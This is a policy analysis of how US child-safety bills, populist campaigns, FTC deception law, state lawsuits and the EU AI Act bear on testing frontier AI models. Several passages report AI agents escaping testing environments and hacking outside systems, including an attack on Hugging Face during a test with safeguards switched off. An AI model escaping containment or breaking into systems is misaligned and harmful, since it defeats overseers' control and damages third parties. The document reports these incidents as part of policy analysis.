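| AB 1064, final version | Newsom vetoed it in October 2025 | Indirect: a company might have to retrain or replace a model that failed | No companions for children unless "not foreseeably capable" of listed harms |
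| SB 243 | Became law in October 2025 | Little or none | Reminders, self-harm protocol, crisis referral |
| Adam's Law (SB 1119) | Became law in September 2026 | Indirect: auditors may examine how the model behaves in a companion | Audits, risk assessments, crisis protocols, time limits, notices to parents |
| GUARD Act | Reached the Senate floor in April 2026 | Indirect: criminal penalties give companies a reason to retrain models | Ban on companions for minors, disclosure to all users, age verification |

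Senators John Curtis and Adam Schiff introduced another chatbot bill in June 2026 (Ripon Advance, *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis*, 2026). Senators Andy Kim and Jon Husted also introduced one in July (News 12, *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots*, 2026).

Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who worked at OpenAI from 2018 to 2024, told Transformer that he was glad policymakers took child safety seriously but feared a patchwork of laws, each aimed at a different risk. He worries that a patchwork leaves gaps, while industry groups complain that it costs companies money. He would prefer federal transparency and auditing rules for frontier companies that include risks to children among the risks they cover.

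His design is better, but it needs Congress to pass a general frontier law first, which it has not done. A legislator who waits for that law gives up protections that are available now. The patchwork becomes a more serious problem if legislators pass a chatbot law and then feel they have dealt with AI.

### The Kids Online Safety Act and age verification

A 22–0 committee vote does not guarantee that a bill will become law. The Senate passed the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA), which is mainly about social media, by 91 votes to 3 in July 2024, but the House never held a floor vote and the bill died with that Congress. Blumenthal and Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, tried again with a new version, which a Senate committee unanimously approved on 5 August 2026 (Hagen, 2026, *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*).

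The two chambers disagree about the bill's central duty. The Senate version requires platforms to take reasonable care in designing features to prevent or reduce specified harms to minors. In June the House voted 266 to 117 to pass a package that instead calls for reasonable policies and procedures. Blackburn and Blumenthal refuse to support a law without the duty of care. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objects to that duty because he thinks platforms would remove lawful speech to avoid liability. At the end of September he blocked an attempt to pass the bill without a recorded vote. Biometric Update's *KOSA stalls in Senate as age assurance moves into online safety debate* says the bill's remaining route was an ordinary floor vote in the session beginning 9 November, followed by a deal with the House before 3 January.

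This should worry those who hope to build rules for frontier AI on child safety law. Nearly everyone in Congress favours protecting children, but members disagree about a duty covering design, the kind of duty Livingstone recommends and the kind that would be most useful against other dangers.

Age verification divides supporters too. Both versions of KOSA state that they do not require it, but a platform's duties under both depend on what it knows about a user's age. The Congressional Research Service expects that some companies would check ages to learn whom the rules protect, while others might apply the protections to everyone. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, warns that age checks could involve identity documents or facial analysis. Adults would have to give up some privacy so that companies could identify children. Applying the protections to everyone avoids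 this but also limits what adults can see or say, which strengthens the American Civil Liberties Union's free speech objection to both bills.

The choice between protecting all users and checking ages also matters for frontier safety. Protecting all users requires a company to change its product, and perhaps the model, whereas a company that checks ages can turn children away and leave the rest as it was. Weiss calls age assurance "the linchpin" of most regulation for children, and the GUARD Act depends on it. If Congress passed the act, adults could still use the same companion, running on the same untested model.

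## The case for framing AI regulation as a check on big technology firms

Populist campaigners focus on the companies rather than on children. They argue that firms that profited from social media while it harmed people should not write the rules for AI. They also say that executives, however careful they are, have no right to decide everyone's future, because the public did not elect them and cannot vote them out.

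On this argument, a voter can want outsiders to test frontier models without believing that AI might kill everyone. Hawley takes roughly this position. At a Senate hearing on 30 September 2026, he said he did not know whether AI threatens humanity's existence, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*. AI executives had recently been asking for regulation, and he said "No to them writing the regulations."

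### Populists of the right and left

Woolf's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* describes a split in Trump's movement between technology investors and nationalist populists. Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, lobbied against the moratorium and has spent more than a year warning his podcast audience about job losses. Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a Republican congresswoman from Georgia, called the moratorium a violation of states' rights and said she had voted for the budget bill without knowing the moratorium was in it.

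Some religious conservatives have a deeper, theological objection to AI. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI told Woolf that many evangelicals believe God made humans in his image and that nothing should supersede them. Joe Allen, who covered AI for Bannon's podcast, considers it blasphemous to try to build something greater than the human mind. A milder group of ministers, who wrote to the White House in May 2025, wanted AI to accelerate, but "responsibly".

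On the left, the best-known figure is Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, and unions do much of the organising. Supporters of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) include the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation. The Congress of Christian Leaders also signed it. The Future of Life Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, promoted the declaration as a response to companies that harm children, eliminate jobs and concentrate power in the hands of a few billionaires. In September 2026 Sanders and Bannon both called for stronger oversight at the Pro-Human Assembly. Stan (2026) reports in *Hit the brakes* that Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, backed a pause on advanced AI the next day.

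The left and right share an opponent in big technology firms but want different things. Gage describes left-wing AI Populists as concerned with who controls the technology, so a powerful model under public control might satisfy them. It would not satisfy Allen, who objects to anyone building it. Both sides worry about jobs, but on the right the worry can take a nationalist form. Gold (2026), in *Conservative AI safety group proposes export controls, visa restrictions*, reports on an "America First" platform from Humans First, the conservative group behind the letter discussed below. The two sides unite most easily over data centres, though environmentalists complain of ecological damage and many conservatives complain that distant elites are imposing on a town.

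### The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act

The Hawley–Blumenthal bill shows that a senator with populist motives can propose a serious frontier safety provision. Under the U.S. Senate text, it would work as follows:

1. A company comes under the act if it designs, owns or substantially modifies a system above the 10²⁶-operation threshold, or takes steps to begin training one. Its duties can therefore start before the model exists.
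2. The company joins the testing programme, which the Department of Energy has 90 days to set up, and supplies whatever material the department requests.
3. The department tests for the dangers that the bill lists, such as loss of control. Its testers have to attack the model's safeguards at least as skilfully as real attackers would, and bring in independent assessors where feasible.
4. The department gives the company a report on the risks and recommends ways to contain them.
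5. A company that stays out of the programme may not release its system, and it owes the daily fine of at least $1 million even if it has released nothing.
6. Within 360 days of enactment, the energy secretary sends Congress a plan for permanent oversight, including licensing requirements, and then updates it every year.

The bill is less clear about whether a company can release a system while its tests are still running. It requires the department to "offer" testing and makes permission to release depend on taking part and supplying materials, but it does not explicitly require the tests to finish first. A company that had answered every request could argue that it was free to release the system. The department could reply that taking part includes waiting for the results.

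The ban on deployment also covers only access outside the developer's custody, including open-source release, so a company could keep using an untested model internally. This gap matters because in July 2026 an AI system broke out of its developer's own testing environment. A company that did so would still have to join the programme, so the department might at least know that the model existed.

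Libertarians object to the bill for a different reason. Reason's *Democrats and Republicans Both Want To Regulate AI* (2026) warned that the department could nationalise a system it judged too dangerous, which would discourage anyone from building better ones. The bill only tells the department to draw up options for Congress, including nationalisation, in case superintelligence seems likely. Still, a company might reasonably hesitate to give its model weights to the officials drafting those options.

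The U.S. Senate referred the testing bill to its Commerce Committee on 29 September 2025, the day Hawley introduced it, and had taken no further formal action by June 2026. The same two senators got the GUARD Act through the Judiciary Committee unanimously. That took a compromise amendment, which limited the age checks to companion chatbots, according to Newsmax's *Senate Panel Advances Bill on AI Chatbots for Kids* (2026). The testing bill also has a less friendly committee chairman, Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who strongly backed the moratorium.

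In September 2026, after AI agents hacked into public websites, Hawley and Blumenthal wrote to congressional leaders to press for a vote. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that Speaker Johnson signalled that there would be no action before the election recess, and that Trump dismissed warnings about AI destroying humanity as a hoax. Cruz was by then discussing a different bill with Senate Majority Leader John Thune and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. According to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), that bill would let the commerce secretary ask developers for proof of reasonable precautions and send government auditors to test their products. It would also stop states from enforcing their own laws on certain AI risks.

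Hawley's testing programme could also become law through a broader bill. A 2026 draft from Senator Blackburn's office combines an AI evaluation programme with mandatory participation, the GUARD Act, and online safety rules for children. Like the GUARD Act, the Hawley–Blumenthal bill will expire with this Congress unless both chambers pass it.

### The Humans First letter

In May 2026 Humans First sent Trump a letter, signed by more than 60 of his allies, asking for "mandatory testing, evaluation, vetting, and government approval" of potentially dangerous frontier systems before deployment, according to Axios' *60+ MAGA allies tell Trump to vet AI before release* (2026). WCBM's *Trump allies push for government testing, approval of ‘potentially dangerous’ AI systems* reports that about three dozen of the signers were church leaders. Bannon and Steinhauser also signed. The Decoder's *MAGA-aligned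 groups want government oversight of frontier AI models* lists staff of the Future of Life Institute and the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group, among the signers.

The letter goes further than the Hawley–Blumenthal bill because it would require officials to approve a model, which also allows them to refuse it. That is the highest of the five grades of frontier safety provision. But the letter is only partly populist. The signatories blamed "unelected elites" who experiment on the public, but the dangers they described to Trump were national security threats, namely bioweapons, attacks on infrastructure and manipulation of financial markets.

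They did not get what they asked for. Axios reported that even administration officials who favoured testing had backed away from government approval. The administration issued an executive order on 2 June, but in July Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), a bipartisan group that campaigns for AI safeguards, was still urging it to add a clear, rules-based process for assessing advanced systems.

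### Two conservative organisations

Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI* traces Humans First to the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit that studies AI risk. Two of the center's staff, Oliver Zhang and Arunim Agarwal, incorporated Humans First in California in January 2026. It opened to the public in March with a left wing and a right wing, rather than as a conservative group, and its first campaign urged politicians to refuse money from AI companies.

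Humans First was founded as a meeting place for left and right, but that arrangement lasted about a month. In April the group became a purely conservative organisation under Amy Kremer, a Tea Party activist who helped organise the rally before the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021. Kremer told the Washington Examiner (*From effective altruists to MAGA*, 2026) that left and right used different vocabularies and worked in "completely different ways". The left wing began to form its own organisation, and Allen, who had helped found Humans First, quit.

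Humans First has acknowledged only one funder, the Center for AI Safety, which gave it a start-up loan. Humans First had not repaid the loan by August, and Kremer would not tell Transformer the amount.

The Alliance for a Better Future, which also started in March 2026, is a coalition of conservative family and child safety groups. Its members include the Institute for Family Studies, the American Principles Project, the Family Policy Alliance and the National Center on Sexual Exploitation. Axios' *New conservative group launches push for tougher AI rules* reports that the Alliance planned to spend at least eight figures in 2026 on lobbying and advertising, but names no donors. Axios and the Alliance's own launch release also listed the Heritage Foundation as a member. The Daily Signal, a conservative news site, did too, but later published a correction saying that Heritage does not belong.

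A larger disagreement is about which side the Alliance is on. Gage calls it a pro-AI group and an ally of Leading the Future, the super PAC network that venture capitalists and OpenAI's president fund to oppose strict rules. The Alliance's own statements contradict this. In Alliance for Better Future's *Pro-Innovation, Pro-Family Organization Launches To Fight for AI Safeguards*, chairman Tim Estes says voters demand "real and strong guardrails" and wants companies to bear liability. Chief executive Janet Kelly said the group would fight technology companies that seek "regulatory and legal amnesty". The Daily Signal names Leading the Future among the forces the Alliance hopes to counter.

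The Alliance's published aims place it among the conservatives who want regulation, though nobody can rule out industry money while its donors remain unnamed. It calls itself "pro-innovation" and spent money on Republican Senate candidates, which may explain Gage's label, but neither fact makes it an opponent of regulation. Its aims mostly concern children, liability and state protections, so Congress could meet many of them and still leave frontier models untested.

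### The charge of a manufactured movement

In March 2026 the conservative writer Jordan Schachtel called Humans First "astroturf", or fake grassroots. His essay in The Dossier, *Astroturf and EA Dollars*, blames effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money to where evidence suggests it does the most good. The movement's donors have paid for much of the work on AI risk. David Sacks, then the White House's leading AI adviser, shared the essay with the words "a censorship power play". According to Fortune (2025), he had already complained in November 2025 that "propaganda money" from the same donors had turned Americans against AI.

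Schachtel's evidence mainly concerns the group's origins and funding. He pointed to the incorporators' jobs at the Center for AI Safety, and to more than $12 million that the center had received from Coefficient Giving, a foundation backed by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. He said the organisers had recruited Allen to win over conservatives, and that people from organisations close to effective altruism almost filled the group's early Instagram account. Townhall's *There's a Hidden Left-Wing Network Powering the 'Conservative' Rebellion Against Data Centers* (2026) relates that Fox News Digital later reported that an Illinois Green Party chapter had organised one of the group's protests and that several others drew small crowds.

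The people he accused replied quickly. Allen said that he had worked on the subject for years and that nobody could tell him what to say, according to NBC News' *MAGA and progressives unite to push back on big AI*. The Center for AI Safety wrote that "the less influence [effective altruism] has on AI safety, the better". Kremer said that Moskovitz had given the center nothing for several years, that Humans First had taken no money from him, and that it was independent by the time she joined.

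Schachtel is right about how Humans First began. One of its organisers confirmed the loan to NBC News, and Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, confirmed the incorporation. But his evidence doesn't show that the movement's anger is fake. Hawley, Greene and Bannon were fighting the moratorium months before Humans First existed. Schachtel concedes that Bannon and the broadcaster Glenn Beck may be sincere, and says the organisers "harvested" their views rather than creating them. Most campaign groups do the same. Schachtel also has an interest of his own, since he advises Innovation Council Action, and the Innovation Council promotes Trump's plan to speed up AI.

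Ties between safety donors and populists go beyond Humans First. Humans in Control, a cross-party group that wants an international agreement not to build uncontrollable AI, publicly appealed for donors and volunteers on the Effective Altruism Forum. In July 2026 the Anthropic-funded group Public First Action included Hawley in a $15 million campaign for Republicans, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI safety group launches $15 million campaign for Republicans*. Hawley had introduced his testing bill ten months earlier, so the campaign can't explain the bill.

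### Data centres, censorship and liability

People who are angry at a company can easily direct that anger at the data centre it wants to build nearby. Humans First held a national day of protest against data centres in July 2026 and announced a bus tour on the same theme for September. At a protest in Kenilworth, New Jersey, the local organiser Renee Spaziani told Transformer that she was focused on stopping the data centre. Most of the other protesters Transformer interviewed knew little about Humans First beyond its name.

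Campaigns against data centres can win. In November 2026, voters went against the industry in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. But blocking a data centre does not make anyone test a model, and the developer can build in another town. Kremer hopes these protests will bring people into the wider cause, and she also argues for AI safety when she meets members of Congress. So far, the Kenilworth protesters are better evidence for the objection than for her hope.

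Fear of censorship can draw people to the coalition or turn them against safety rules. When Kremer took over Humans First, she attacked the billionaires who "deplatformed President Trump" and, in her view, silenced critics of Covid policy. A supporter who joined for that reason might prefer a law against content moderation to a test for bioweapons. Schachtel appeals to the same fear to oppose safety rules, claiming that they would let progressive institutions decide what AI may say. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill and the Humans First letter give him little support, since both concentrate on weapons, infrastructure and similar dangers. However, the bill lists "a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition, and healthy labor markets" among its adverse incidents. It is hard to see how an Energy Department laboratory would test for that, and an official with a political agenda could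 interpret it broadly.

Some populists also reject the reason for testing frontier models. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) notes that the safety movement's new allies don't necessarily share its most extreme fears. Roger McNamee, a technology investor who criticises corporate power, told Woolf that a statistical process applied to stored data could not lead to existential risk unless it put so many people out of work that they revolted. Someone who believes this may support strict rules on layoffs but see no point in testing models for loss of control.

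The bill Hawley outlined in September 2026 would make companies liable for damage by AI agents they had designed recklessly, with criminal penalties if they knew an agent could commit crimes and failed to build safeguards. Fear of a lawsuit might make developers more careful, but the law would apply only after the damage was done. Hawley also rejected an antitrust exemption for AI companies, which they might need in order to agree among themselves to slow down. Such an agreement looks like collusion to a populist, though someone who fears a catastrophe might welcome it. Hawley has not given up on testing, since he and Blumenthal had asked for a vote on their testing bill only two weeks before he outlined the liability bill.

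## The case for consumer protection, and the Federal Trade Commission's power over deception

The liability bill that Hawley outlined in September 2026 would have to pass Congress. Officials who treat AI as an ordinary product can start with Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which has prohibited "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce since 1938. Every state has a similar statute. The case for consumer protection framing rests largely on these existing laws, because campaigners can push for their enforcement without first winning a legislative majority.

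Enforcers can also rely on the same kind of law while holding very different views of AI's dangers. Andrew Ferguson, the Republican who chairs the FTC, said in September 2026 that he would resist describing AI agents as actors with "wills and desires of their own". He thinks developers should answer for what their agents do and that existing legal tools are enough, according to The Straits Times' *US trade commission chair suggests AI developers should be liable*. Less than three weeks later, Idaho sued OpenAI and warned of "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse", as Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) reports.

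Both parties use the consumer protection argument. In August 2025, a bipartisan group of 44 state attorneys general warned a dozen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about chatbots that held sexual conversations with children, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Demands Companies End Predatory AI Interactions with Kids* (2025).

### Deception and unfairness

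The FTC set out its test for deception in a 1983 policy statement. Mondaq (2026) summarises its three parts, all of which the commission has to show:

1. The company made a representation, left something out or engaged in a practice that is likely to mislead. The commission need not prove that the company meant to mislead anyone.
2. The consumer was acting reasonably in the circumstances. It can be enough that a company misleads a "significant minority" of consumers, a standard that National Law Review (2026) quotes from the commission.
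3. The point was material, meaning that it was likely to affect the consumer's decision, such as whether to buy.

Unfairness is a separate test that does not require a misleading claim. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, they cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it.

The unfairness test is hard to meet partly because Congress thought the commission had once used its power over unfair practices too aggressively. In 1978 the commission proposed limits on television advertising of sugary foods to children. The *Washington Post* mocked the plan as a "great national nanny", and Congress cut back the commission's powers, according to Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026).

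The International Harvester case shows how the tests for deception and unfairness differ. The company sold tractors that could spray hot fuel at the driver, and the commission's staff argued that offering a product implied a basic level of safety. The commission rejected this theory in 1984 because it would expand deception "virtually without limits", but it accepted that the company's silence was unfair. In *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*, Moriarty (2026) uses the case to criticise the commission's recent work on AI. Under the 1984 decision, a developer that releases an untested frontier model and says nothing about testing has probably not deceived anyone.

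### A safety test that never happened

Suppose a developer's website promises that outside experts check every model before release to see whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. A competitor is about to launch, so the developer releases its new model without the check and leaves the promise on the website.

The first two parts of the deception test are easy to meet because the promise is explicit and false, and a reasonable reader would take "every model" to include the new one. It makes no difference if the engineers believed the model was harmless.

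Materiality is harder to prove. The commission normally presumes that an explicit claim is material, but the developer could argue that people who pay for help with their emails do not choose a chatbot for its bioweapons testing. Most of the people a biological weapon would kill might not be customers. The case would be stronger if the customer were a hospital or bank that had asked about safety testing before signing a contract.

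Small changes in what the developer says would change the legal position considerably.

| What the developer says | Deception claim | Unfairness claim |
|---|---|---|
| "Outside experts test every model", but they did not test this one | Strong, if the promise matters to buyers | Needs evidence of likely and substantial injury |
| "We care deeply about safety" | Weak, because the claim is too vague to be false | The same evidence |
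| Nothing about testing | Weak after the tractor case | The same evidence |
| "We have not tested this model" | None on this point | The same evidence, and the developer will argue that buyers knew the risk |

Even if the commission won on its strongest claim, the developer might not run the test it promised. The commission could order the developer to stop making the false promise, but the developer could comply by either running the test or deleting the promise. The commission also usually cannot fine a company for a first violation of Section 5, although it can seek penalties if the company later breaks an order.

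### From robot lawyers to companion chatbots

The FTC began by targeting cruder claims than this. In September 2024, under Biden-appointed chair Lina Khan, it announced five cases as Operation AI Comply. Free Press (2026), a media advocacy group, cites the operation as an example of the commission using Section 5 against deceptive claims about AI.

One of the five was against DoNotPay, which advertised "the world's first robot lawyer". The commission alleged that the company had never tested whether its chatbot performed as well as a human lawyer. The order became final in February 2025, after Ferguson had taken over as chair. It prohibited the deceptive claims and required the company to pay money and notify past subscribers. Advertisers need evidence for factual claims about performance, so deception law can indirectly require testing, at least from a company that wants to keep making such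 claims.

The commission went further in its case against Rytr, which sold an AI writing tool with a feature for producing customer reviews. It alleged that the tool filled reviews with details the user had never supplied, and that Rytr was therefore giving people the means to deceive others. Ferguson, then an ordinary commissioner, dissented from the 3–2 decision. The final order of December 2024 barred Rytr from offering the feature, but the order did not last.

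In July 2025, President Trump's AI Action Plan directed the FTC to review earlier orders and seek to set aside any that unduly burdened innovation. The commission set aside the Rytr order that December. In *The Federal Trade Commission's Current Approach to AI Regulation*, DiResta sees the agency moving away from legal theories that might burden innovation while continuing to pursue false claims about AI products.

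This distinction weakens the case for using the FTC against severe misuse. A model that helps someone plan a cyberattack resembles Rytr's review writer more than DoNotPay's AI lawyer, because the complaint is about what a customer might do with it. A developer can now point out that the commission abandoned a case against a tool that made deception easier.

In September 2025 Ferguson's commission ordered Alphabet, Character.AI's parent company, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to provide information about chatbots that act as companions, including how they tested the chatbots for harm to children before and after release. It used Section 6(b) of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which lets it study an industry without accusing anyone. The companies have to answer, but the orders do not require a company that does no testing to start.

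### The "suppression of accuracy" statement

On 1 July 2026 the FTC used the same deception authority for a different purpose when it proposed its *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). Executive Order 14365 had told the agency to explain when deception law overrides state laws that require changes to a model's truthful outputs.

The commission reasons that AI companies have promised, openly or by implication, to give the best answers they can, so a company that secretly trains its model to serve some other aim deceives its users. It cites Anthropic research in which users accepted a model's output without independent checking more than 90 percent of the time. The company's motive makes no difference. *The Hidden Agenda*, by aicentral, lists ideology, public pressure, employees' politics and compliance with state law among the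 motives the commission considered. Unintended errors in a model's output do not count as deception. A company can avoid liability by telling users what it is doing, though a line buried in the terms of service would not be enough.

If Colorado's AI Act leads a company to adjust its AI's answers to avoid discriminatory results, and the company does not tell users, the FTC (2026) thinks the company may be deceiving them. The commission therefore claims implied preemption, because a state law that pushes a company into deception would conflict with Section 5.

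Section 5 can support such different policies because Congress did not list the claims it forbids. Much depends on what a reasonable consumer expects, and the commissioners are the first to judge that. Khan's commission thought consumers needed protection from exaggerated claims about products and from fake reviews, and Ferguson's commission added hidden ideology. Colorado passed its law to protect people from discrimination by AI systems, and the FTC is now treating possible compliance with that law as deceiving consumers. The NCLC's *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* objects that the commission wrongly equates removing bias with making a model less accurate.

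Kevin Moriarty thinks the statement is less of a threat to state law than it looks, and he finds no serious argument for preemption in it. He reads it as applying to what companies claim about their models, not to what the models say. So a company may make its chatbot as progressive as it likes, as long as it doesn't lead users to expect otherwise. *The Hidden Agenda* takes the broader view that the commission is treating the model's behaviour itself as the representation. Moriarty's reading fits the disclosure rule better, because a clear notice can remove the deception without changing the model's behaviour.

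But Moriarty also thinks the statement gives the FTC surprisingly broad power over AI companies. If users are entitled to rely on an implied promise of impartiality, they might also be entitled to rely on an implied promise that their data is secure, or that product recommendations serve them and not an advertiser. A later commission could try to argue that a company offering a frontier model implies that somebody has tested it for serious dangers. The commission rejected a very similar theory in the tractor case, so a court might reject this one.

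*Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future* (2026), by those two groups and EFF, makes the fullest legal objection. The groups argue that the First Amendment protects a developer's choices about how a model answers as a form of expression. They compare the proposal to an agency telling newspapers that, because readers expect the truth, they must change their editorial practices or print a disclaimer. They also worry that a future commission could use the same power over answers about climate science or vaccines. In *Public Comment re*, from the libertarian Cato Institute, Inserra, Huddleston and Londoño (2026) share the FTC's concern about state laws but doubt that regulators should decide what counts as accurate.

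The FTC also faces a technical problem, because it writes as if a model had a natural, accurate state that developers then distort. Mondaq's *Truth Isn't A Factory Setting* argues that developers can't build a useful model without choosing what it should aim for, so there is no neutral version to compare it with. PYMNTS's *The FTC Is Coming for AI's Honesty Problem* adds that the FTC has no test to distinguish deliberate distortion from error.

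These objections do little to weaken the case of the skipped bioweapons check. A company's records would usually show whether the check took place, and nobody would have to decide what an unbiased answer looks like. The three groups accept that the FTC has "ample authority" over security representations and marketing claims. A court could therefore reject everything in the statement about ideology and still let the commission enforce a safety promise.

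The proposal also lets companies take some safety measures, such as limiting their models to prevent cyberattacks. Openly refusing to explain how to make a nerve agent probably isn't deceptive. It is less clear that a developer could secretly give suspected criminals worse answers, and disclosing the practice only in its terms of service might not be enough.

As of early September 2026, the FTC had not finalised the statement or said when it would. A final version would show how the commission intends to enforce the law but would not by itself create new legal duties.

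### The investigation of AI developers

On 30 September 2026 the FTC confirmed that it was investigating AI companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI. Technology executives had signed a voluntary safety accord at the White House the day before (Ruberry, 2026, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*). The agency had opened the investigation that summer, after AI agents escaped from testing environments and broke into other organisations' systems.

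The FTC's power over deception comes from Section 5 of the FTC Act. The Pulse of NH's *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) says the agency is investigating allegations of unfair or deceptive acts and potential harm to consumers. In mid-October it sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands, a type of subpoena, for documents about safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. Anyone building a deception case would want both the marketing materials and the incident records, to compare what the companies promised with what they did.

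Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026) reports that each demand ran to more than 50 pages. On 26 October the FTC also required Anthropic executives to testify, and people at other AI companies received similar demands. The investigation includes METR, an independent research group that both companies had used to analyse incidents. This could help the commission find out what outside evaluators actually checked, but it could also make evaluators more cautious about what they put in writing, which would be unfortunate for anyone who wants more outside testing.

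Some of the facts don't fit consumer law well. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, an AI company, during an internal test, the immediate victim was a business, and OpenAI was not selling anything to it. Ferguson has suggested getting around this by applying the FTC's authority over companies that fail to disclose data breaches to AI developers as well. The legal wrong might then be failing to disclose an incident, which is easier to prove than a loss of control but doesn't address what caused the incident.

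By 4 November the FTC had announced no legal action against either company, but Anthropic told investors in the filing for its stock market listing that the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to the design of its models. A developer may change its behaviour before any court rules on what Section 5 requires.

### State attorneys general

State officials have moved faster than the FTC. On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, and it also named chief executive Sam Altman as a defendant. Florida alleges that the company marketed ChatGPT as safe while the chatbot gave dangerous medical advice and helped users plan killings, according to EPIC (2026). Florida is suing under its deceptive practices law, along with claims such as negligence and strict liability, and seeks penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, PPC Land (2026) reports. A state can thus seek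 a fine in its first case against a company, which the FTC usually cannot do.

After the Hugging Face attack, 15 states led by Iowa wrote to OpenAI, complaining that it had switched off safeguards for the test without making sure that its testing environment was isolated (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). They demanded that OpenAI stop all the tests that had led to the hacking until it could show that it could run them in a controlled way. Alabama then issued a subpoena to find out whether OpenAI had broken the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act (Alabama Attorney General, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026).

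The states' anger is understandable, but developers switch off a model's safeguards in such tests to find out how dangerous it is. An attorney general who stopped the tests altogether would reduce the risk from testing but leave the company knowing less about the risk from the model itself. The demand for proof of control is more sensible because it would let testing continue once the environment was secure.

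The suits that eight states filed in October come closest to the example of the skipped safety check. The states accuse OpenAI of misleading people into thinking that ChatGPT undergoes adequate safety testing. If a court agrees, it will have treated a statement about testing as something a consumer protection office can enforce. Because "adequate" is a matter of opinion, the states' claim will be easier to prove if they find a specific test that OpenAI described but did not perform.

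The states are also asking for much more than honest advertising. Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026) reports that they want OpenAI barred from developing models that can improve themselves unless it can ensure that those models are aligned with human values. Such an order would resemble the highest of the five grades of frontier safety provision, a power to block a model. It would be an extraordinary remedy for misleading marketing, but the states also claim that OpenAI has created a public nuisance, which gives a court broader grounds to restrict the company's conduct.

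The suits are less bipartisan than the 2025 letter. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that all the suing attorneys general except Arizona's are Republicans, and that 42 attorneys general took part in the 2023 litigation against Meta. A small group can still get results if others join later. In August 2026 Meta reached a settlement with nearly every state, valued by Fortune at $18 billion. Meta agreed to stronger protections for children, but the settlement does not bind its competitors.

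### The AI LEAD Act

Consumer protection also includes product liability, but as the Garcia case showed, a judge may treat a chatbot as a product for some claims and not for others. In September 2025, Hawley and Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would classify AI systems as products under federal law.

The attorney general, the states and injured people could then sue a developer over a defective design, a failure to warn or a broken express warranty. The warranty claim overlaps with deception law, because a company that guarantees a safety procedure and skips it may have broken a warranty. The defective design claim is more important for companies that promise nothing, because a plaintiff could argue that a careful developer would have tested the model and found the defect.

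The bill would give developers a financial reason to test, but it doesn't specify any tests or appoint anyone to check the results. A plaintiff would also have to show an injury to sue. Like Hawley's testing bill, it will expire with this Congress unless it is enacted.

### Promises and duties

A deception case can lead to years of outside audits. In 2012 the FTC settled charges that Facebook had broken its privacy promises, and the order required independent audits of the company's privacy practices every two years for 20 years. A similar order against an AI developer could require outside audits of its safety work, the third of the five grades. But the commission would need to name the tests it requires. In 2018 a federal appeals court threw out its order against LabMD, a medical testing company, because an instruction to maintain reasonable data security was too vague to enforce. An order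 for "reasonable" frontier safety would invite the same objection.

The FTC could in principle use its power over unfair practices against a developer that has made no promises. In 2015 another appeals court allowed it to sue the hotel group Wyndham for unfairness over poor data security. But hackers had already stolen Wyndham customers' data, so the injury was easy to show. For a model that nobody has used yet, the commission would need evidence that substantial injury was likely, and the best evidence would come from tests the developer had not run.

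Deception law also gives developers a reason to promise less. A company that publishes a detailed safety plan gives officials statements to check, while a competitor that publishes nothing avoids this scrutiny. Section 5 does not require anyone to publish a plan, but legislators can remove the competitor's advantage by requiring every frontier developer to publish one. A false statement in the plan could then expose a company to a deception claim.

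## Product safety as the legal basis of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act places safety duties on frontier developers even if they have promised nothing to their customers. The EU adopted it in 2024 as a regulation, a type of law that binds companies directly in all 27 member states. Its drafters wrote it as product law largely because the EU's treaties gave them no general power to regulate dangerous technologies.

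### Article 114 and its limits

The Act rests mainly on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which lets the EU harmonise national rules so that its internal market works. If France and Italy each wrote their own AI rules, a company might have to adapt its product before selling it across the border, and a common rule removes that obstacle. American industry groups make a similar argument against differing state laws, but they use it to ask for less regulation, whereas in Europe it gave legislators the legal basis to regulate. Article 114 also requires the European Commission, the EU's executive, to aim for a high level of health, safety and consumer protection when it proposes such rules.

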